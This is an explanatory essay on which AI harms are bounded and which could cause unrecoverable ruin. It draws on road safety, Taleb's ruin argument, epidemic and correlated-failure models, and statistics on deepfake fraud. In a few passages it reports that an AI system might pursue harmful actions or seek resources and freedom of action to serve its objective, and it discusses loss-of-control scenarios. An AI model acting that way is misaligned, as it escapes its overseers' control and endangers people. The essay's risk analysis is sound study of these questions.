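# Which AI harms are bounded and which could be unsurvivable

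## What is the difference between a bounded and an unbounded harm?

Some harms consist of many limited losses, which may add up to a large total, while others could cause a single loss too large for society to recover from. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the harms that people attribute to AI systems, or fear from them, range from fraud with cloned voices to the release of an engineered disease. A society can recover and learn from some of these, but perhaps not from others.

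Road crashes do great harm in total, though no single crash threatens a country. In *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 1.16 million road deaths in 2025, or about 3,200 a day. A WHO fact sheet from May, *Road traffic injuries* (2026), gave a slightly older figure of 1.19 million a year and put the cost of crashes at 3% of gross domestic product in most countries.

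People have also learned from road crashes. Global rates of road injury and road death each fell by more than 30% between 1990 and 2023, according to a study in Lancet Public Health that AP (2026) reported. iRAP's *WHO new data* reports that from 2011 to 2025 the number of deaths fell by 9% and deaths per head of population fell by 21%, while the world added more than a billion vehicles. Progress is uneven. WHO reports that deaths rose by 17% in its African Region and fell by 36% in its European Region. WHO recommends that planners assume people will always make mistakes on the road, and that they choose speeds, road layouts and vehicle standards that let people survive the crash.

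### The two terms

A harm is bounded if some identifiable mechanism limits the damage from one event to a level society can survive. The limit on a car crash is physical, since a few vehicles carry limited energy and can only hit the people near them. A harm is potentially unbounded if no known mechanism reliably stops one event short of ruin, which is a loss from which the society that suffers it cannot recover. A catastrophic harm is a very large loss, but it is ruin only if that society cannot recover.

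"Unbounded" is a relative term. Every harm has an upper limit because populations and wealth are finite, so the test is whether that limit lies below the point of ruin. The answer depends on the society, since a flood that a large country can recover from could destroy a village. It also depends on what people know at the time. The definition includes "potentially" because someone may later find or build a mechanism that stops the harm.

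The terms "bounded" and "unbounded" apply to a harm pathway, which is a chain of causes leading from an AI system or its use to a loss. The same language model might give one patient bad medical advice and help an attacker write code to attack a power grid. These are two pathways, and each needs to be classified separately.

### What counts as one event

An event is all the losses from one cause, however many victims or places they reach. If two drivers fall asleep on the same night and crash, those are two events, but a brake defect in a million cars is one event, even though police would record the crashes separately, in different towns, over several years. A crash-by-crash tally would look like ordinary accidents and hide the mistake at the factory. Analysts who study correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, worry about this kind of record.

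Under this definition, harms count as one event only if their common cause is a particular occurrence or flaw, such as a leak or a defective part. A standing condition like the existence of cars does not qualify, because then all road deaths would be one event caused by the invention of the car. Some cases will stay arguable, so anyone who calls a harm bounded should say how they counted events.

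### Four properties that people run together

Discussions of dangerous technology tend to conflate four things: the size of the largest possible event, how quickly the probability falls as events get larger, the total harm, and the chance of recovery. A harm can be extreme in any one of these ways without the other three. Road traffic, for example, is extreme only in the total harm it causes.

The tail of a loss distribution holds the rare, large losses. When losses add up over many events, they are heavy-tailed if the largest single event can dominate the total and thin-tailed if none can. Taleb, Read, Douady and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, illustrate the difference with body weight and wealth: nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Forest fires are a heavy-tailed harm with a modest upper limit. One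 fire can burn more land than the rest of the season's fires together, but oceans, deserts and mountains stop it, and forests usually grow back.

The standard example of a very large single event is the 1984 leak of a pesticide chemical at Bhopal, India. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, called it the worst civilian technological disaster in history, with several thousand dead and nearly 200,000 injured. India survived it as a country, and in an ordinary year chemical leaks kill far fewer people than cars do. A large worst case also doesn't require a heavy tail. If every plant held the same quantity of the same gas, every full leak would be about the same size, and no single leak could account for most of the total harm from many leaks.

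A harm can be permanent without being large. Morone and Woodhouse mention drinking-water aquifers that take centuries to regenerate after contamination. If the aquifer serves one small town, the loss will outlast everyone who lives there but threaten nobody outside the town.

Whether a harm is bounded depends on the largest possible event and whether recovery from it is possible, not on the yearly total. A heavy tail in the distribution of losses is evidence that the worst loss so far may be a poor guide to the worst possible loss, though it is difficult to estimate a tail from a short record.

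### Learning by trial and error

Road safety improved because people could study a crash and try something different. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky generalized this pattern in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing damage, with resilience, which means learning from damage and recovering in better shape. He argued that resilience is usually the better strategy, though society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

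In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that a demand for guarantees against error would have prevented the development of the steam engine, because first models are rarely reliable and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. He also argued that the dangers that might occur are endless compared with those that do, so a society that guards against all of them uses up the resources it would need for a danger it failed to foresee. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, add that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how probable it is and what remedy is effective. Resilience requires less foresight and relies on general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation.

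The book also describes what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice: the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay (Short 1990), quotes him as recommending that people "sample the unknown in small doses". Both ideas require errors to be survivable, because a part's failure can benefit the whole only if the whole survives it. The Three Mile Island accident met this condition. Morone and Woodhouse report that the average dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1% of their annual background radiation.

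*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) concedes that if the slightest error could spread through the system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Wildavsky's critics thought he underestimated how often this situation arises. Short objected that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. Even Katzman (1988), in a friendly review of *Searching for Safety*, allowed that pessimists could consider the question unsettled for nuclear weapons and genetically engineered microorganisms.

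Morone and Woodhouse find that trial and error works badly when an error affects the whole globe, when its consequences are irreversible, when there are too many sources of trouble to watch, and when the evidence comes late. The harmful effects of the pesticide DDT, for example, took some twenty-five years to establish. Late evidence is dangerous even where each exposure is minor, because use of the product keeps growing while nobody sees the error. In the five areas of American regulation they studied, from toxic chemicals to the greenhouse effect, officials often tested in advance and built in protections to limit damage instead of waiting to learn from experience.

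### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues defend a narrow form of the precautionary principle for errors that nobody survives. The principle holds that a suspected risk of severe public harm is reason enough to hold back an action until its proposer has shown that it is safe. Their argument has five premises.

1. Ruin is final. A gambler who has lost everything cannot return to the table, and an extinct species does not come back.
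2. Small chances of ruin accumulate. Someone who accepts a tiny risk once, on the ground that it is tiny, has the same ground for accepting it again, and with enough repetitions ruin becomes practically certain.
3. The loss is infinite. The authors measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts, so destruction that lasts forever has no finite size. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit.
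4. Experience cannot give the warning. A clean record shows only that ruin has not happened yet, as with a player who has survived several rounds of Russian roulette.
5. Analysts can recognise the dangerous activities without computing a probability. They need to establish whether the harm can spread through a connected system or must stay local.

"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) concludes that where harm is systemic and heavy-tailed, nobody should act without near-certainty that the action is safe. For other harms, it accepts the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. A road accident is a bounded harm because a person who crosses the street at the wrong moment does not cause others to do so, and others may even learn from the accident.

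If each exposure carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is 9.5% after a thousand exposures, 63% after ten thousand, and more than 99% after fifty thousand.

### Replies to the argument

That result assumes that the risk stays constant. Suppose instead that it halves at each exposure, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 and so on. These risks add up to 2 in 10,000, so the total chance of ruin stays near 0.02% however long the activity continues. When exposures are independent, ruin is certain in the long run only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. Even then, the long run may be too distant to matter. If the second exposure carries half the original risk, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the chance of ruin would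 reach 63% only after a number of exposures with more than 4,000 digits.

A society can keep taking a risk of ruin if it reduces the risk fast enough. Nobody learns from ruin itself, so the society has to learn how to reduce the risk from tests, near misses and smaller failures of the same kind. There may be few of these for some harms.

The premise of infinite loss causes more trouble. An infinite loss multiplied by one in ten equals an infinite loss multiplied by one in a trillion, so under the rule a reckless act counts as no worse than a nearly harmless one. Taken literally, the rule forbids any action with a chance of ruin, and inaction too, since a society that declines to build a defence against asteroids also runs a risk. Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare the precautionary principle to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake determines the choice whatever the odds. They also complain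 that the principle's supporters assume regulation itself does no damage to health.

Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by arguing that the earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so some classes of risk are "practically of probability zero". This is sensible, but it introduces a cut-off below which a probability no longer counts, so somebody still has to estimate probabilities. It would serve their purpose better to treat the loss as very large but finite. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths, somewhat fewer than road accidents cause in a year. Counting the generations who would never be born raises the figure by an amount that philosophers dispute, but the risk can still be weighed against other things.

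The rest of the argument depends mostly on deciding which activities can cause ruin, as the authors' verdicts show. They accept nuclear power in small quantities because accidents are local and well studied, and they exempt vaccination. They condemn genetically modified (GM) crops because, they argue, the plants crossbreed with wild relatives and can't be recalled, farmers grow them over vast areas, and nobody has adequately tested their effects on ecosystems or health.

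Ronald Bailey, in an article that the Genetic Literacy Project reposted as *Nassim Taleb ducks out of debate on GMO safety* (2016), objected that Taleb and his co-authors simply assume that GM crops are among the ruinous activities, after which the prediction of doom follows trivially. Another critic, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), denied that "GMO" is a coherent category, which would mean that no single verdict could cover all GMOs.

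Taleb and his co-authors reply that biologists have no special authority on this question, just as a carpenter has none on the odds at roulette. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015), who is generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this passage. But a probabilist can work out the odds only after someone has listed the wheel's slots, and whether ruin is among the possible outcomes of a GM crop is partly a question of biology. Evidence that a modified gene spreads shows that people could not easily recall it, but not that it does harm wherever it goes or that the harm would be total. For both of those claims, Taleb and his co-authors rely on how little anyone has tested. A reader who finds the claims implausible can accept all the paper's mathematics and still treat GM crops as an ordinary risk.

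## Which features decide whether a harm can grow without limit?

Taleb and colleagues sort dangerous activities by asking whether the harm can spread through a connected system. But spreading is only one of the ways in which a single event can become very large, and some harms that spread everywhere do little lasting damage. Six questions cover more of the ground, and anyone can put them to any harm pathway:

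1. Does the harm spread itself?
2. Do many systems share one flaw?
3. Is someone, or some system, searching for the worst outcome?
4. Does the harm outrun detection and response?
5. Does it use up something scarce that limits it?
6. Can people repair the damage?

A harm is more likely to be unbounded if the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, and more likely to be bounded if the answer to either of the last two is yes.

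### Harms that spread themselves

A computer worm copies itself onto new machines, which then do the same. Mathematicians model this spread as a branching process, in which each case produces a random number of new cases, with an average of *R*, the reproduction number. If *R* is 0.9, the first case leads on average to 0.9 new cases, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The average total, including the first case, is 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), or 10. If *R* is 0.99, the average total is 100, so a 10% increase in *R* makes the average outbreak ten times as large.

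Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*, reach the same result by counting the infections that isolation prevents. They calculate that isolating one newly infected patient prevents *R*/(1 − *R*) further infections on average, where *R* is the reproduction number. At an *R* of 0.9, that is 9 infections. They add that the formula fails when *R* is very close to 1, because it then gives more infections than there are people.

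Individual outbreaks vary widely around these averages. If new cases arise independently at random, about 41% of outbreaks at *R* = 0.9 end with the first case, while nearly 2% grow past 100 cases.

Once *R* reaches 1, the sum no longer has a finite value. An outbreak with *R* above 1 may still die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until something else stops it. In the simplest epidemic model, it stops because too few people are left who have not had the disease. Suppose the outbreak eventually infects a fraction *A* of the population. If each infected person makes *R* infectious contacts at random, everyone receives *RA* contacts on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−*RA*). The people who receive none escape infection, so *A* = 1 − e^(−*RA*). For *R* = 2, about 80% of the population catches the disease. The model assumes that people mix at random, are equally susceptible,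 and do not change their behaviour as the disease spreads.

Early luck can hide this danger. At *R* = 2, about 20% of introductions die out if new cases arise independently. The share is much higher for diseases with superspreading, in which a few patients cause most of the infections, and is about 84% at the degree of superspreading that Roberts and colleagues use as their example. Someone who had watched five such outbreaks die out might reasonably think the disease harmless, but the sixth could still infect most of the population.

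### Many systems with one flaw

A harm can reach many places at once without spreading between them. Suppose 1,000 systems each fail independently on 1% of days. About 10 fail on a typical day, and a day with more than 20 failures happens about once every two years. The chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

Now suppose the systems share one flaw, and the condition that triggers it occurs on 1% of days. On most days nothing fails, but on three or four days a year all 1,000 fail together. The average is still 10 failures a day, so a regulator who looked only at the average could not tell the two cases apart. A hospital network with staff to cover 20 failures would cope almost every day in the first case but collapse several times a year in the second.

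Most real systems fall between these extremes. If the failures of any two systems in a group of *N* have a correlation of ρ, the share that fails varies as much as it would among *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent systems. With a correlation of only 0.01, 1,000 systems are equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

AI systems are vulnerable to this problem because many products run on the same few models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents built on large language models (LLMs) traded on the answers to 50 questions. Ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and they tended to be right or wrong together. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

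Buying AI models from several developers may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, even though the models come from three different companies. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

A high correlation between models does not prove that they share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Difficulty explains why both models failed, but it does not as easily explain why they gave the same wrong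 answer. All of this evidence comes from answers to questions. Deployed systems with the same flaw will fail together only if they meet the conditions that trigger it at about the same time.

Systems can also fail together because they depend on one another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives the example of a bug in one model that triggers failures in the systems that rely on it. A failed component can also overload its neighbours, as in a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that a connection between two systems alone does not show that a failure will spread, since spare capacity and fallback procedures may absorb it.

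### A search for the worst outcome

Accidents happen more or less at random, but attackers can choose which failure to aim for. Suppose a system can fail in 10,000 equally likely ways, one of which is ruinous. On average, only one accidental failure in 10,000 will be ruinous, while an attacker who knows which failure that is can target it directly.

Backups also protect less well against attackers than against accidents. If two independent safeguards each fail by accident on one day in 1,000, both will fail on the same day only once in a million days. That calculation doesn't hold for an attacker, who can defeat the first safeguard and then work on the second. In the extreme case, described in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020), someone who wants to leave no survivors can anticipate people's plans for survival and act against them.

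Few attackers want to cause unlimited harm. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that in most conflicts people do harm as a means to something else. A thief, for example, needs victims who still have money. Attackers may also lack the knowledge or equipment to carry out the worst attack they can imagine.

The searcher can also be an AI system, which may select a harmful action because it serves the system's objective. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the system need not be conscious or hostile to do this. More resources or freedom of action could be useful for many different goals, though they add that this does not mean every capable system must seek power.

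### Speed and delay

The damage a growing harm does before anyone responds depends on how many times it has doubled by then. A harm that doubles every day grows about 1,000-fold in ten days and a million-fold in twenty, so taking twenty days to respond instead of ten makes the harm about 1,000 times larger.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that a response is weaker when the harm makes it difficult for people to cooperate, does not look dangerous at first, or moves too fast. Slow harms can also escape notice. People used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health.

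A harm can be very fast without being very large. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American stock indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour, too fast for most investors to react. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for the gradual loss of human control, because the trading algorithms became entrenched over years and then failed within minutes.

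Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in deployed AI systems with the time people need to assess each change and respond. If changes come faster than responses, people may fall behind. But existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour without any new response, or a developer may delay deployment.

### Something that runs out

A fire dies when it has burned the available fuel, and an epidemic slows as it runs short of people to infect. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* derives the standard result that a disease cannot take off once more than 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune, where *R* is its reproduction number in a population with no immunity. For *R* = 2, that is half the population. An epidemic that starts without any immunity overshoots this level and infects 80% of the population before it ends, because the people who are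 infectious when it passes 50% go on infecting others.

The limit also has to take effect soon enough. A disease that infects 80% of a population and kills half of those it infects eventually runs short of people to infect, but by then it has killed 40% of the population.

Human effort is a common limit on harm, and AI may remove it. A swindler who phones victims one at a time can make only so many calls a day, while software can make thousands at once. The harm is still bounded by the number of people with money to steal, but one operation can do far more damage before it reaches a limit. Anyone who relies on a scarce resource to bound a harm should therefore check whether AI makes that resource plentiful.

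### Repair

The word "ruin" covers several kinds of permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, the permanent loss of the capacity for civilisation, and a state in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never regain meaningful influence over their future. Recovery does not have to bring back the old institutions or technologies. They also point out that showing a loss is permanent requires explaining why every realistic route back has closed, and that a failure to recover by some chosen date is not enough.

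People have considerable resources for recovering from a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that humans live all over the planet, that some spend months without outside contact, and that some have several years of stored food. Recovery becomes much harder if the same event destroys both a system and the means of repairing it. They give the example of a plan for handling power cuts that is stored only on a computer, where nobody can read it once the power fails. A second disaster soon after the first can also destroy a society that would have survived either one alone.

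### Thresholds

Some systems stay safe until a condition passes a critical level, then change abruptly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, examines when such a change would produce heavy-tailed losses. The model has one control parameter, which might represent the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on a system. This parameter varies at random and sometimes crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to another state, with a loss that depends on how far the parameter is past the threshold.

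Whether the losses have a heavy tail depends on the relation between the loss and *d*. There are two cases.

- **The loss is largest just past the threshold.** If it is proportional to 1/*d*^*k* for some positive *k*, a loss greater than *y* occurs only when *d* is smaller than a multiple of *y*^(−1/*k*). The probability of such a loss falls in proportion to *y*^(−1/*k*). This gives a heavy tail with a tail index of 1/*k*, where the tail index is the number that says how fast the chance of a loss falls as its size grows. With *k* = 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. The result holds for any smooth distribution of the parameter that gives it some chance of landing just past the threshold.
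- **The loss grows with the distance.** If it is proportional to *d*^*k*, a very large loss requires the parameter to go far past the threshold. The losses then have a heavy tail only if the parameter does. If the parameter has a maximum, so does the loss.

Perrier's theorem mixes these cases. It assumes that *d* shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, but derives the tail from a formula in which *d* increases with the loss. Each case works on its own, but together they don't show that crossing a threshold generally produces a heavy tail. Perrier describes the model as a toy, does not test it on data, and says the paper is under peer review.

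Branching processes are similar to the first case, except that the loss grows as the process approaches the threshold from below. Suppose that outbreaks have reproduction numbers (*R*) spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected size of an outbreak, 1/(1 − *R*), is then above 100 for one outbreak in 100 and above 1,000 for one in 1,000. In a real population, this pattern would stop when an outbreak ran out of people to infect.

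There is some evidence that AI systems have thresholds. *QUIVER* (2026) describes experiments on a system in which several AI components pass results to one another. When the experimenters altered the output of one component, the rewriter, the later steps kept the same structure if the change was below about 0.25 on the paper's scale. Above that level, 37.5% of runs took a different course. The data on small changes were sparse, so the true threshold may be lower. The experiments measured changes in the system's steps, which may be harmless.

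### How the features combine

None of the six features can cause ruin on its own. The common cold spreads by itself and reaches almost everyone, but people recover within days. The flash crash happened faster than people could respond, but it did no lasting damage to the economy. If the only copy of a manuscript burns, the loss is permanent but does not threaten society.

Some of the features are not necessary either. A large asteroid does not copy itself, exploit a shared flaw or look for weak points, yet it could end civilisation by filling the air with dust and stopping crops from growing. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) observe in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* that dust and toxins can travel around the world without replicating. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways for a harm to reach a global scale. It may start large, like an asteroid, grow through a few points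 of leverage, such as the chain of command over nuclear weapons, or cascade through many smaller steps, as an epidemic does.

Ruin requires that one event becomes very large, that no scarce resource stops it in time, that any response fails, and that nobody can repair the damage. Self-spreading, shared flaws and deliberate search are three ways an event can become that large. A pathway that lacks all three may still be dangerous, but one whose damage people can reliably repair cannot lead to ruin. Similarly, in Avin and colleagues' scheme, a global catastrophe needs a critical system that breaks down, a way for the breakdown to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. A regional crop failure has only the first, so it falls far short of a global catastrophe.

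Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given risk as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. Halving any of these halves *p*, so they advise spending money where another halving costs least. For example, a large asteroid that hits the earth will almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, which makes *g* very hard to reduce. It is better to reduce *c* by deflecting the asteroid or *e* by storing food.

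The second and third probabilities are the chances that those defences fail given that the earlier ones already have, and it is easy to get this wrong. If each of the three probabilities is 1 in 10, the chance that all three defences fail is 1 in 1,000. But if whatever defeats the first defence, such as a war, also weakens the other two so that each fails half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 40.

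Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies a system's capability by its autonomy, its access to other systems and other factors, because a zero for any one factor would make the whole risk zero. A system with no autonomy can still help a person do harm, and one with no direct access to the outside world can act through people who follow its advice.

### A scheme with seven dimensions

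Chin rates six catastrophic AI risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, on seven dimensions. *Intent* is whether anyone means to do harm. *Competency* is whether the harm comes from an AI system that works well or one that fails. *Entity* is whether humans or AI systems cause the harm, and *polarity* is whether it comes from one agent or from several interacting. *Linearity* is whether the harm has a direct chain of causes or one with feedback and cascades. *Reach* is whether the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity or also on third parties. *Order* is whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of one.

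| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single agent | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single agent | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single agent | Linear | Internal | First |
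| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internal | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

These ratings cannot distinguish bounded harms from unbounded ones, because no dimension covers a harm's maximum size, its speed or whether people can reverse it. Chin mentions a list in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that includes speed and irreversibility, but neither is among the seven dimensions. As a result, a poison that kills people in one building gets the same ratings as a contagious disease. Some ratings are also hard to accept. Chin rates the reach of sudden loss of control as internal, although the scenario ends in human extinction. Chin also describes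 the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable in the text but not in the table.

The scheme has a different purpose, to match risks with ways of managing them. For instance, it matches intentional misuse with checks on customers, and harms from several interacting agents with a map of their interactions. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the paper does not estimate probability or severity.

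### A known limit or a clean record

People call a harm bounded either because they know of a mechanism that limits it, such as the small amount of energy in a moving car, or because nothing worse has happened so far.

The second reason is much weaker. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Economic data from the 1980s onwards had been so stable that people called the period the "great moderation", while financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another, so one firm's failure could more easily bring down others. The data were accurate, but they came from a system that had not yet been tested by such a failure. There is even less evidence about the worst AI harms. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes the tail properties as unknown for losses from infrastructure failures, energy failures, biological releases and military escalation caused by AI.

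Knowing what mechanism limits a harm also tells people what to monitor. If they believe that fraud stays small because swindlers have to make their own calls, they know to worry when software starts making the calls, which a clean record alone would not tell them. The same six questions apply to the mechanism itself. For example, a thousand emergency shut-offs may share one software flaw, an attacker may disable them, or a harm may spread before they activate.

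A mechanism that looks sound on paper may fail in practice, so its track record also matters. Road crashes have tested the physical limits on the harm from a collision millions of times, in every sort of vehicle and weather. This is good evidence that the limits hold, because a failure would have shown up. Ten years in which nothing strained a limit are much weaker evidence that it works.

Under this definition, a harm is bounded if an identifiable mechanism reliably stops it, even if nobody can prove that the mechanism will never fail. For many everyday harms, such a mechanism is easy to name. A chatbot that gives one customer the wrong opening hours can waste that customer's afternoon. If the same error reaches every customer of every shop that uses the model, the total harm is larger, but each customer still loses only an afternoon, and the shops can correct the hours.

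## Do AI-enabled fraud and deepfakes stay bounded?

Deepfakes are synthetic images, videos or recordings that imitate a real person, and criminals use them to pose as someone the victim trusts. AI reduces the human effort needed for fraud, but other limits still keep the loss from any one fraud far below the level that could ruin a society.

### How an impersonation fraud works

A voice-clone fraud starts with a recording of someone the victim knows, which the criminal may find on social media. Software copies the voice and makes it say whatever the criminal wants. In a "distress" scam, the victim hears what sounds like a relative claiming to be in trouble and to need money at once. In the business version, someone who sounds or looks like an executive orders an employee to make an urgent payment. The money goes to an account the criminals control, and they quickly move it to other banks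 or into cryptocurrency.

The best-known case happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what seemed to be the officer and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Arup said its finances and operations were unaffected.

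Impersonators had stolen more than this without deepfakes. Between 2013 and 2015, a Lithuanian man took over $100 million from Google and Facebook by sending forged invoices in the name of a real supplier. A convincing fake makes a fraud more likely to succeed, but the size of the loss depends on how much money the victim controls and how much the thief can transfer before somebody notices.

### What limits the loss

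A scam can take only as much as the victim can raise, but that can include money from borrowing or selling property. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes one woman who was about to sell her house to invest $500,000 in a scam, and another victim who was about to borrow $400,000. A company can lose much more than a household, but many companies require a second person to approve large payments, and they can set similar limits for AI agents that make payments.

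Banks cap the size of transfers, warn customers about suspicious payments and check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, a name check can catch a criminal who poses as the victim's solicitor and supplies new account details. It does less against an investment scam, in which the victim trusts the recipient and pays despite the warnings. These scams often begin with small payments that look normal.

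A quick report can also get money back. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal, or 58%. In one case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because an earlier victim had complained, so the city's bank could recall the money. But the $679 million equals about 3% of all losses reported to the centre that year. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which is much harder to recall than a bank transfer.

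Reimbursing victims limits their losses without reducing what criminals gain. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible victims who were tricked into sending money. The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 between UK accounts by individuals, charities and very small businesses. *Pay.UK discusses why data sharing is key in tackling authorised push payment* (2026) reports that 89% of these losses were refunded, up from about 65% before the rules. Across all such frauds, including those outside the rules, UK Finance found that victims got back 61% of their losses in 2025, and 20% in frauds that impersonated a chief executive.

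The consumer group Which? points out that the rules do not cover international transfers or transfers within the same bank. Fraudulent international payments doubled in 2025, and those within the same bank nearly quadrupled. Criminals may be looking for gaps in the rules, though the figures do not show why the payments increased.

It is less clear whether the rules reduce fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review that found lower losses in the first year. But UK Finance reported that losses through Faster Payments, the main system the rules cover, rose 20% in 2025. The two sources cover different periods, so both may be right.

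### The official figures

The FBI centre received about a million complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The average loss was $20,699. The centre labelled 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. The table gives the figures for all complaints and for four types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | All losses | Average per complaint | AI-related losses | Average per AI-related complaint |
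|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $20,700 | $893 million | $39,900 |
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $118,500 | $632 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $123,000 | $30 million | $224,100 |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $40,100 | $19 million | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $24,600 | $7 million | $27,200 |

The average AI-related loss is nearly twice the overall average, but this does not show that AI makes each fraud larger. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, account for 71% of AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. The average AI-related loss from business email compromise, where criminals pose as executives or suppliers, is based on only 135 complaints. A few very large losses can also raise these averages, so they are a poor guide to what a typical victim loses. Distress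 scams with cloned voices cost victims just over $5 million in total.

The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI. This could include a complaint about a fake AI trading program even if the criminals used no AI, and would leave out a victim who never realised that a voice was synthetic. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses shows how many victims fail to notice AI. But criminals can also run investment scams without AI, so the gap alone cannot show this. Actual losses from AI-enabled fraud could be higher or lower than $893 million.

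In Britain, UK Finance counted £1.28 billion in losses from payment fraud in 2025. Of this, £576 million came from 248,070 cases in which criminals tricked people into sending money, an average of about £2,300 per case. A case means one account, so a victim with two accounts can appear twice. UK Finance gives no figure for losses involving AI.

British losses to people posing as chief executives fell by 53% to £5.6 million, and losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%, although one might expect better impersonation to increase both. UK Finance credits public warnings for the second fall. Investment scam losses rose by 40% to a record £221.5 million, which could include scams with deepfake endorsements. In the United States, losses to people posing as government officials almost doubled, though few of the complaints mentioned AI.

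### More attempts, but the same limits

AI lets criminals contact more people, in more languages and with fewer obvious mistakes. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, reports in a UK Finance publication that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025. BioCatch attributes the rise to social engineering, which means manipulating people rather than breaking into computers, but does not measure how much of the rise is due to AI.

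AI allows one criminal operation to reach more victims, though it doesn't give any of them more money to lose. All the losses from one campaign count as a single event. The FBI describes a call centre in India that took more than $48.7 million from over 600 Americans. If software replaced the callers, such an operation could grow much larger.

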